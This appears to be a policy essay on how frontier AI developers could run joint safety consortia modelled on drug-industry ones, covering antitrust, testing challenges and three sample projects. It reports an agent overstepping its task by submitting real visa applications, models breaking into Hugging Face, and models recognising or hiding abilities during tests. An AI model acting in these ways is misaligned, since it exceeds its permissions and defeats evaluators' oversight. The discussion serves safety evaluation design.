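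Critics also fear that an exemption would protect the companies that are already ahead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name". If the leading developers agreed that every new model needs $20 million of safety tests, testing one model would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $100 million. The tests might still be necessary, but the leading developers should not be the only ones deciding that. Gomez has an interest in keeping such costs down, and the leading developers have an interest in the standards they propose.

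Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company in the lead may benefit if everyone stops where they are. Amodei's motives don't determine whether the danger is real, though, and Karpf agrees that commercial competition can make the danger worse. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

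Antitrust specialists seem to favour guidance over an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower release of new capabilities. Most rejected a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly. The arguments are useful, but this is not a reliable survey, because the Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the respondents.

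For joint research, guidance looks like the better first step. It could confirm that developers may exchange test methods and incident reports, and the agencies could revise it if companies abused it. Guidance would not stop a private suit like *Buist*, but a plaintiff would have much less to challenge in joint research than in an agreed slowdown.

A law that required developers to stop at certain danger levels would be a safer basis for a slowdown than one that allowed them to agree among themselves. Felstead notes that obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. A legal duty would also bind developers that refused to join, and elected officials would set the limits. Amodei has since moved in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include independent testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic has meanwhile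 begun working with embedded evaluators, which requires no agreement with a rival.

### Is antitrust law really the obstacle?

Much of the evidence that antitrust law blocks safety work comes from people who want the law changed. Leading developers have called for legal clarity for years, and some of their employees say off the record that company lawyers prevent cooperation. These accounts may be accurate, but a company that doesn't want to help a competitor would also have reason to blame its lawyers.

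Distillation provides the best evidence that the law matters. Every leading developer loses when somebody copies its model this way, so rivalry alone doesn't explain why the Forum's members had not discussed countermeasures. The members would gain from legal protection, but Meserole described a specific conversation that had not happened, which is more informative than a general complaint about legal uncertainty.

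Developers also appear able to cooperate under existing law when they want to. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models after the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines, and the talks with Google DeepMind began without a waiver. Antitrust law doesn't obviously explain SpaceXAI's absence from the Forum. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central factor but accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

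The law therefore seems to be a serious obstacle to joint slowdowns and joint action against particular customers, but a smaller one to ordinary safety research. When that research involves unreleased models, rivalry is probably a larger obstacle than the law.

New guidance from the agencies would help to show which explanation is right. It could state that developers may exchange signs of distillation, reports of accidents and methods for testing released models. If the Forum's members then began sharing much more within a few months, their lawyers had probably been holding them back. The 2015 cybersecurity exemption could have provided similar evidence, but Just Security reports only that it made the law clearer and gives no figures on whether companies then shared more.

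## Where AI safety research differs from drug safety research

Antitrust law seems to leave AI developers plenty of room for joint safety research, but they lack other conditions that helped drug consortia. For example, the FDA could accept a test that drug companies shared, and AI developers have no regulator quite like it. The consortia also developed their test on rats, whose kidneys hardly changed from one year to the next, while AI developers replace their models within months.

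### Nobody has to approve an AI model

A shared kidney test was worth paying for because the FDA approves drugs and can qualify tests. No US agency has comparable powers over AI models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the executive order asking developers for early access to new models created a voluntary framework and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The framework covers models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House finished it in August but had not published it by September, so a consortium could hardly have designed a test to fit it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, CBS News, 2026).

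ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the US agency that assesses new models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the Commerce Department. CAISSI has $10 million a year, about a quarter of what C-Path spends. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings on models. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally, which worries people who want the agency's findings to be independent. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times the money, but the government set it up as a research body without the power to approve or block a model.

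The European Union comes closest to the FDA. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU can also be slow to hear of problems. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

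Even in Europe, a developer doesn't need approval before it sells a model, but the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, credits colleagues with the idea that these duties could push developers to collaborate. The Act also presumes that a developer has met these duties if it follows an official European standard that covers them. A consortium could therefore try to get its test into such a standard, which would be AI's closest equivalent to qualification, but official standards usually take years to write.

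Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) suggests a middle course, in which AI developers would write shared tests and the government would enforce them. The American financial industry writes some of its own rules this way, through a body that a federal agency supervises, and the electricity industry does the same with its rules for preventing blackouts. For AI, this arrangement would suit a small agency, because the companies would do most of the technical work. They could also write lenient tests, so the agency would need enough experts of its own to notice.

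AI developers can share useful work without a regulator. They can warn one another about an attack without asking CAISI, just as TransCelerate's members accept one another's training certificates without asking the FDA. But they lack the main commercial reason to spend years proving that a test is reliable, because no official decision depends on the proof.

### A test subject that keeps changing

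The kidney consortium could combine rat studies from different years because the organ stayed the same. Readings from untreated rats drift a little, but researchers can detect that and adjust for it. An AI developer's next model may have new abilities and fail in new ways, so a test's success on the old model is weaker evidence that it will work on the new one.

Tests also become too easy. Evaluators then need harder tasks and need to know how long those tasks take skilled people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. Twenty people working 40 hours a week could complete 3,200 hours of work in four weeks. A million dollars is a lot for a university but very little for a frontier developer. Five developers in a consortium could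 pay about $200,000 each for results that all of them need, which is a good argument for forming one.

A more serious problem is that a model, unlike a rat in a drug study, may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of test cases and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate is then 2%. If the next model is just as dangerous in real use but recognises 95% of test cases, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, and the new model looks four times safer.

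Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, and developers that pool examples from real use would have more varied and realistic material for this than any one of them has alone. Evaluators can also check how often a model mentions that it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A consortium would have to validate its methods of disguising tests again for each new generation of models, which the kidney researchers never had to do.

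### Two years for rats, twelve for people

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months it therefore grows by a factor of

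2^(*t* ÷ 3.6),

or about ten times a year. Applied to the drug consortia's timetable, the formula gives these figures:

| Stage | Time taken | Growth in AI time horizons over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| First submission of the rat kidney markers to the FDA's reply | 10 months | About 7 times |
| Getting two of the consortia started, according to a Pfizer executive | At least 18 months each | At least 32 times |
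| Launch of the kidney consortium to acceptance in rats | 2 years | About 100 times |
| Launch to qualification in people | 12 years | About a trillion times |

The last figure is useless as a forecast because nobody can assume growth will continue at this rate for 12 years. The others are more worrying. If AI developers took as long to agree on a contract as the drug companies did, the models they had in mind at the start would be several generations old before any research began.

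Critics dispute how much the time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A hundredfold increase in the horizon therefore doesn't make a model a hundred times more capable or dangerous. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the two-year increase from about 100 times to between 67 and 170 times.

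Naam (2026) raises a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts based on METR's chart with records of how AI performs on real work inside two developers. At a required success rate of 80%, the forecast horizon was 33 times as long as the recorded one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI's performance on real work would stay about 18 months behind the chart. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, so real abilities are also improving more slowly than the chart shows. Even if they double only every 7.2 months, they grow tenfold in two years, which is still too fast for the kidney consortium's timetable.

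Much of the kidney project's time went on problems that AI researchers don't have, such as finding patients whose kidneys a drug might injure. A developer can often run an AI evaluation on several models within days. The slow parts of a joint AI project would be designing good tests, agreeing on contracts and waiting for somebody to review the evidence.

AI may not speed up test design very much yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are much better at work that a computer can check, such as writing the software that runs a test.

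A consortium therefore has to keep validation short. Suppose a test can tell models apart until their time horizon has grown sixteenfold, which takes 14.4 months at METR's rate. If validation takes two years, the test will be obsolete before anyone can rely on it, but if validation takes three months, developers can use the test for about 11 months. Validating a *method* of producing tests would be better still, because evaluators could then write new tasks without repeating the whole process. Brookings makes a similar point about mobile phones, whose common standard has evolved from 1G to 5G along with the technology. Any approval should also have an expiry date, which the FDA's qualifications did not need.

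### Safety methods that also improve the product

A urine test for kidney damage helps a company judge its drug, but sharing the test doesn't reveal how to make the drug. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the product. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful to customers and can also make it safer. Developers can use a set of difficult tasks to test whether a model could act dangerously without supervision, but they can also use the tasks to train a model to work without supervision.

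A recent study of Anthropic shows how this limits sharing. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters for safety because people may lose control of AI that improves itself quickly. METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace, according to Newsroom America. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

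If all members of a consortium receive the same improvement, none of them loses ground to another, which answers the commercial objection. The safety objection remains, because giving every AI developer a better training method may make all their models more capable before anyone knows how to control them. Giving every drug company a better kidney test doesn't make any drug more toxic.

The problem is much smaller for work that gives a rival little help in building a stronger model, such as a report that an AI agent deleted a customer's files or a method of spotting stolen accounts. Developers could share this work freely and keep training methods out of the joint work. For material in between, METR's arrangement is a useful precedent. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.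 However, readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

### Secrets instead of patents

Drug companies can share data on a patented compound because the patent stops rivals from selling it. AI developers depend much more on secrecy. A patent on a training method would be hard to enforce, because a rival could use the method inside its own data centre without anyone noticing.

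This difference is smaller than it looks, because drug companies also found ways to use unpatented data together, through federated learning in MELLODDY and an honest broker in eTOX. For many tests, AI developers have an easier option, because an evaluator can prompt a model through its normal interface without learning how the developer built it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't have to exchange training methods to test each other's released models.

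Secrecy is an obstacle when researchers need to know how a developer trained a model, for instance to find out why it started to deceive its users. An independent evaluator with access to the company's records could investigate instead, much as METR did at Anthropic, but other developers would get the results later and in less detail.

### A handful of developers

TransCelerate has 18 members and eTOX had 13 drug companies, while the Frontier Model Forum has six. Brookings complained in 2024 that a handful of companies controlled the most advanced models. Felstead reports that RAND has seen signs that this market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply it more cheaply than several, although others dispute that the market is too concentrated.

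Free-riding is less tempting when an industry has few firms. In the earlier example, the test isn't worthwhile if only four firms pay for it. In an industry of five, a firm that stays out therefore gets no test and would have done better to join. With six firms, the other five would still run the test, so the sixth would gain by free-riding.

The disadvantage is that joint research may leave few independent attempts at a problem. Suppose 12 drug companies each try a different approach, and each approach has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is

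1 − 0.8¹² = 93%.

If six of the companies replace their approaches with a joint one that is no better than the others, seven approaches remain and the chance falls to 79%. With only five AI developers, the chance starts at 67%. If four of them combine their approaches into one, two approaches remain and the chance falls to 36%. To bring it back to 67%, the joint approach would need a 59% chance of working, nearly three times that of any single approach.

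Felstead argues that joint testing helps developers avoid the blind spots of any one company. That is true if each developer adds its own tests, but if they all adopt one common test and drop the rest, they will all miss the same problems. A consortium of AI developers should therefore share data and testing tools but leave each member to pursue its own solutions. It could also pay outside teams to work separately on the same problem. Universities, non-profits and government institutes already do some independent safety research, but they depend on developers for access to the most capable models.

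Pooled figures also protect confidentiality less well in a small group, so an honest broker may have to publish ranges instead of totals, or publish nothing.

### Results that could help attackers

Unlike drug consortia, an AI consortium can't always publish its results without helping someone do harm. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Questions that test a model's knowledge of biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves.

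Publication can also ruin a test, because developers train models on text from the internet. Suppose a model would get 40% of the answers right, but it saw half of the questions in training and remembers their answers. It would score 100% on that half and 40% on the rest, or 70% overall.

Computer security specialists have long dealt with a similar problem. They publish general advice, share the details of an attack with a smaller group they trust, and often wait until companies have fixed a fault before describing it in public. AI developers could likewise publish a finding and its severity while restricting the method. Sharing within a limited group is not necessarily an antitrust problem. The US antitrust agencies cleared the way for sharing information on cyber threats in 2014, saying that such information was typically very technical and quite unlike information about prices or business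 plans. Brookings argues that the same is true of information about AI safety.

But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to catch mistakes. The FDA published the second reading of the kidney slides, which showed that the markers performed worse than the consortium had reported. With a secret AI test, someone outside the consortium should have full access and the right to publish an overall verdict. The consortium should also admit small developers that can keep the material secure, because otherwise the companies that most need the test may never see it.

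### Records without a common format

The companies in eTOX had decades of animal studies to pool, many with broadly similar designs. Curators still had to standardise the terms to make the studies easy to search. AI developers' records are much younger, and the developers have no standard way to run an evaluation or write up an accident. Felstead found very few public details about how the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange information, so outsiders can't easily tell how comparable their records are.

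Small differences in method can matter a lot. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A developer that allows one attempt reports a success rate of 30%. Another allows ten attempts and counts any success, and if the attempts are independent it reports

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%.

Both have described the same model correctly, but anyone who compared the two figures would think that one model was far more dangerous.

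Inconsistent test data is easier for AI developers to fix than it was for drug companies, which could not repeat thousands of animal studies to make them match. AI developers can agree on a common method and rerun it on any model they have kept, often in a few days. Old results also become less useful as models change, so an AI consortium loses less by starting without an archive. It can't rerun an accident, though, so its members should decide early what every incident report must contain.

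### Which differences matter most

None of these differences rules out a consortium, but two of them defeat a particular part of the drug model:

| Rank | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Models change quickly and may recognise tests | Defeats the slow validation of one fixed test |
| **2** | No regulator has to approve models | Defeats qualification in the United States and Britain, and weakens it in the EU |
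| **3** | Safety methods can raise capability | Changes the design: keep most training methods out of the joint work |
| **4** | There are few developers | Changes the design: share tests and data but keep research programmes separate |
| **5** | Results can help attackers | Changes the design: publish findings but restrict dangerous details |
| **6** | Developers rely on secrecy instead of patents | Hardly matters for most tests, since brokers and outside evaluators can protect secrets |
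| **7** | Records lack a common format | Hardly matters for evaluations, which developers can run again |

The speed at which AI models change is the most important difference because it would remain a problem even with an ideal regulator. If Congress gave CAISI the FDA's powers and it reviewed tests at the FDA's pace, the tests would no longer suit developers' models by the time it approved them. A fast consortium could still give its members usable tests without a regulator, though members would have less reason to pay for them.

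The overlap between safety and capability matters more than the small number of developers because mistakes in handling it are harder to reverse. Developers that have combined too much of their research can start separate programmes again, but they can't take back a training method once their rivals have learned it.

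## Applying the procedures to three AI safety projects

AI developers should start with joint work that reveals no training methods. Three projects qualify: an archive of incident reports modelled on eTOX, a validated test of one dangerous ability modelled on the kidney markers, and a common security check for outside evaluators modelled on TransCelerate's shared training standard. Nobody has set up any of them in the form described here. The designs are illustrations, and their budgets, deadlines and test results are made up.

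### A shared archive of accidents and near misses

In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October. Other developers' test environments may have the same weakness, and those developers could learn about it from an archive.

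Reporting laws do little to spread such warnings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an incident. The EU's AI Act counts only harm that has happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's law counts mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Twenty applications that nobody processed probably meet neither definition. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, California officials said that even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell below their threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require developers to share the lessons with one another.

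The Frontier Model Forum is the natural convener because its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they learn only for nine safety purposes, such as improving evaluations. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures. It also thinks near misses should be shared voluntarily rather than be subject to mandatory reporting.

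To set the archive's scope, members could borrow two definitions from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine its operator's limits or oversight. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. The first definition leaves out cases in which an attacker tricks the model, but the Forum's existing agreement covers those.

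The members also need an honest broker. The Forum would be a poor choice because it belongs to the companies that write the reports, and a government agency might punish companies for what they report. METR has handled confidential records at Anthropic, but a company may not want its evaluator to see every near miss. A non-profit that neither builds nor evaluates models would be better, provided it hires engineers who understand the reports.

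Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for incident reports. The broker could sort its main fields, and the records behind them, like this:

| Information | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **What the system did, and suspected causes** | All members, after the broker removes identifying details | Other developers need this to look for the same fault |
| **Days before anyone noticed** | All members | Exact dates could match a news story |
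| **Safeguards that failed** | All members, in general terms | Working methods of attack belong in the Forum's existing scheme |
| **Intended use, type of harm, number of people affected** | Broker, which publishes totals | Together they could identify the company |
| **Model name, version and settings** | Broker | They may reveal an unreleased product |
| **Reporter's name and employer** | Broker, until it has no more questions | Members don't need to know |
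| **Users' conversations and full logs** | The company only | They contain personal data and possible evidence |

The broker needs the exact version and settings because investigators use them to reconstruct an event, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains. A rival company reading about the visa applications would learn that an agent had switched from a broken practice website to the real one, and how long its developer took to notice. The rival would not be told which company or model was involved, though it might guess because the consortium has only six members.

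*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that a rare combination of categories can identify a company. The template offers nine intended uses, eight types of harm and nine contributing factors. Even if every report ticked only one box in each list, there would be

9 × 8 × 9 = 648

combinations. If the six members filed 120 reports a year, most combinations would be empty and many of the rest would contain a single report. Sorting by contributing factor alone would give an average of 13 reports in each category, which is much safer to show to members.

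The archive should not rank companies. Suppose developer A has 100 near misses and notices 60 of them, while developer B has 200 and notices 20. B looks three times safer, although it has twice as many near misses. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same objection to comparing driverless cars by their reported crashes. Automatic monitors also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents, so the archive should accept reports from staff as well as from monitoring software.

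Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when the engineers knew, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another developer. This is the hardest legal problem, and eTOX never had it because its reports were about rats, not people who could sue. California exempts reports to the state from its public-records law, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. But that exemption doesn't protect a private archive, and a court might order the broker to hand over its files.

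The broker could remove the company's name from each report after asking its questions. EU aviation rules already require both reporting and the removal of identifying details. The company would keep its original logs, so the evidence would still exist. Members should also file any report the law requires before they write to the archive, because the Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. GovAI's proposal that governments try out legal protection for candid, early reports would help more than these precautions.

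An early sign of failure would be an archive full of incidents that newspapers had already covered.

### Validating a test of hacking ability

Suppose the developers want a quick test of whether a model can break into a small company's network without human help. They first need a trustworthy reference to check the test against, just as the kidney researchers checked their urine tests against tissue slides. Many AI safety tests lack such a reference. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 79 of the benchmarks it reviewed, or 38%, based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. The correct answers usually came from an automated labeller or another AI model, which is like checking KIM-1 against another unproven urine test.

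The reference here could be a two-week exercise in which outside security specialists let the model attack a full replica of a company's network. Either it gets in or it doesn't. The specialists would not know the quick test's result, so they would avoid the bias of pathologists who knew each rat's dose. (If the question were whether a model helps *people* do something harmful, a randomised trial would be a better reference. Even then, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise people's scores by making their answers longer and more fluent.)

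According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a good test should also cover the whole ability. Password puzzles alone are not enough if a real break-in also requires moving between machines unnoticed. The test's scores should agree with an outside measure, here the exercise, and should not simply track something else, such as general programming skill. The scoring guide in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also covers whether researchers have dealt with other explanations, such as memorised answers.

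Hacking is a good first choice because a break-in is a visible event. Vaguer qualities are harder to validate. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), for example, examines HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and first has to investigate whether a single tendency to refuse such requests exists.

The developers supply 60 versions of their models, including retired and half-trained ones. All 60 go through the exercise, and 20 succeed. The developers then train five of those 20 to hide the skill during tests, much as the kidney researchers injured rats on purpose. Finally, all 60 take the quick test:

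| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Able to break in, no training to hide it** | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Able to break in, trained to hide it** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Unable to break in** | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| **Total** | 24 | 36 | 60 |

These counts give

sensitivity = 18 ÷ 20 = 90%

specificity = 34 ÷ 40 = 85%.

Although the test's overall sensitivity was 90%, it caught only three of the five models that were concealing their ability. With only 20 able models in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, and versions of the same model provide less evidence than 20 unrelated models would.

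If developers skipped the exercise whenever the test raised no alarm, they would clear two models that can break into a network. A narrower context of use would be safer. Developers could run the test every week while training a model and start the full exercise as soon as it raised an alarm. They would still put every finished model through the exercise. They would then lose some weeks of warning if the test missed a model, and run one unnecessary exercise if it raised a false alarm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly recommends stating what decision a score is for.

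For cross-testing, every developer would run the quick test on the same ten released models, a step Merck and Novartis skipped with their urine samples. Only a model's own developer and the outside specialists would have access to unreleased versions. If two developers got different results from the same model, they should fix the procedure before spending money on 60 exercises.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body without government oversight around the end of the year, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This body could organise the study, but the companies should not approve their own test. One of the government institutes that contributed to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) could review the evidence instead, if it had no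 part in designing the test. The institute's approval would have no legal force, but outsiders would have more reason to trust it than the companies' own approval.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much openness as possible. A summary by the UK AI Security Institute adds that evaluators should withhold dangerous details, including data for cyber tests. The consortium could therefore publish every number in the table, including the two missed models, and keep the tasks secret. The developers must not promise one another to withhold models that raise an alarm, because that would turn a testing project into an agreed slowdown.

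### One security check for outside evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that only a few private organisations specialise in evaluating frontier models and that they depend on the developers' goodwill for access. They also need deeper access than before. OpenAI notes that evaluators once just asked a model questions, whereas current models use tools and work through many steps. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice, and proposes a set of access levels to fill the gap.

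If four organisations each send five people to six developers, and every developer vets them separately, 120 checks are needed. A common check for each person would reduce this to 20. As with TransCelerate's shared website for trial sites, the saving disappears if only one developer accepts the common check.

The requirements could rise with the sensitivity of the access:

| Access | Common requirements |
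|---|---|
| **Released model with its usual safeguards** | Proof of identity and a signed code of conduct |
| **Unreleased model, or one without safeguards** | Background check, security course, secure laptop and a log of activity |
| **Training records and internal messages** | All of these, plus an escort on the developer's premises |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes most of these measures and warns that vetting and escorts can slow an evaluation. The Forum's members have described their own practices for outside assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), which the group could use as a starting point.

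The check should establish only whether a person can be trusted to keep secrets. Each developer would still decide independently whom to invite and what to show them. The developers are the evaluators' customers, so if they agreed on what to pay the evaluators, they would be fixing prices.

A shared clearance check could also be used to blacklist evaluators. If an evaluator publishes unflattering findings about one developer, and that developer complains until the group withdraws her clearance, she loses access to all six. The group should withdraw clearance only for a security breach, and an evaluator who loses it should be able to appeal to someone whom no developer employs. Evaluators should hold half the votes on the rules.

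*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine her independence. Her own employer should therefore keep the notes. The developer's activity log will still record her test questions, so the contract should forbid the developer from training models on them.

A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay for outside assessments through a common fund that the Forum would help start. Vetting needs a separate, much smaller budget so that a dispute over who pays for evaluations doesn't delay the security checks.

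### Which project to try first

| | Incident archive | Hacking test | Security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convener** | The Forum, with a separate broker | New standards body, with a government institute as reviewer | The Forum, with evaluators holding half the votes |
| **Scope** | Control incidents and near misses | One test for use during training | Whether evaluators can keep secrets |
| **Excluded topics** | Release dates, customers, joint action against anyone | Training methods, promises to withhold models | Fees, findings, whom to hire |
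| **Legal route** | Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The same notice | Business review letter |
| **Funding by six members** | $500,000 each a year | $2 million each, for 60 exercises at $200,000 | $100,000 each a year |
| **Release of results** | Monthly to members, yearly totals to the public | All counts to the public, tasks secret | Rules, refusals and waiting times |
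| **End date** | After three years | Testing ends after three months, approval after a year | After a one-year pilot |
| **First sign of failure** | Reports cover only events already in the news | Developers get different results from one model | Developers repeat the checks themselves |
| **Difficulty** | Medium | High | Low |
| **Legal risk** | High, mainly from lawsuits over the incidents | Medium | Low, if nobody can use it as a blacklist |

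The security check involves no joint research, so a notice under the Act probably wouldn't cover it and it needs a different legal route. A business review letter would take longer, but the check can wait a few months and little about it needs to be kept secret. For the archive, a notice would limit damages in an antitrust case but would not stop an accident victim's lawyer from asking for the reports.

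A founder should try the security check first. The developers would reveal very little to one another, and if the pilot failed, they would have lost a year and a combined $600,000. The check would also make the other projects easier, because the specialists who run the hacking exercise need access to unreleased models and the broker's engineers will handle secrets from all six companies. But the check won't find any dangers itself, so it would be disappointing to stop there.

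The archive should come next, and its staff could start during the pilot by entering incidents that companies have already made public. This would reveal disagreements over terms and categories before any confidential reports arrived. The US government may also help with the format, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. The hacking test can wait until the members have worked together for a while, because it costs the most and its approval lasts only a year.
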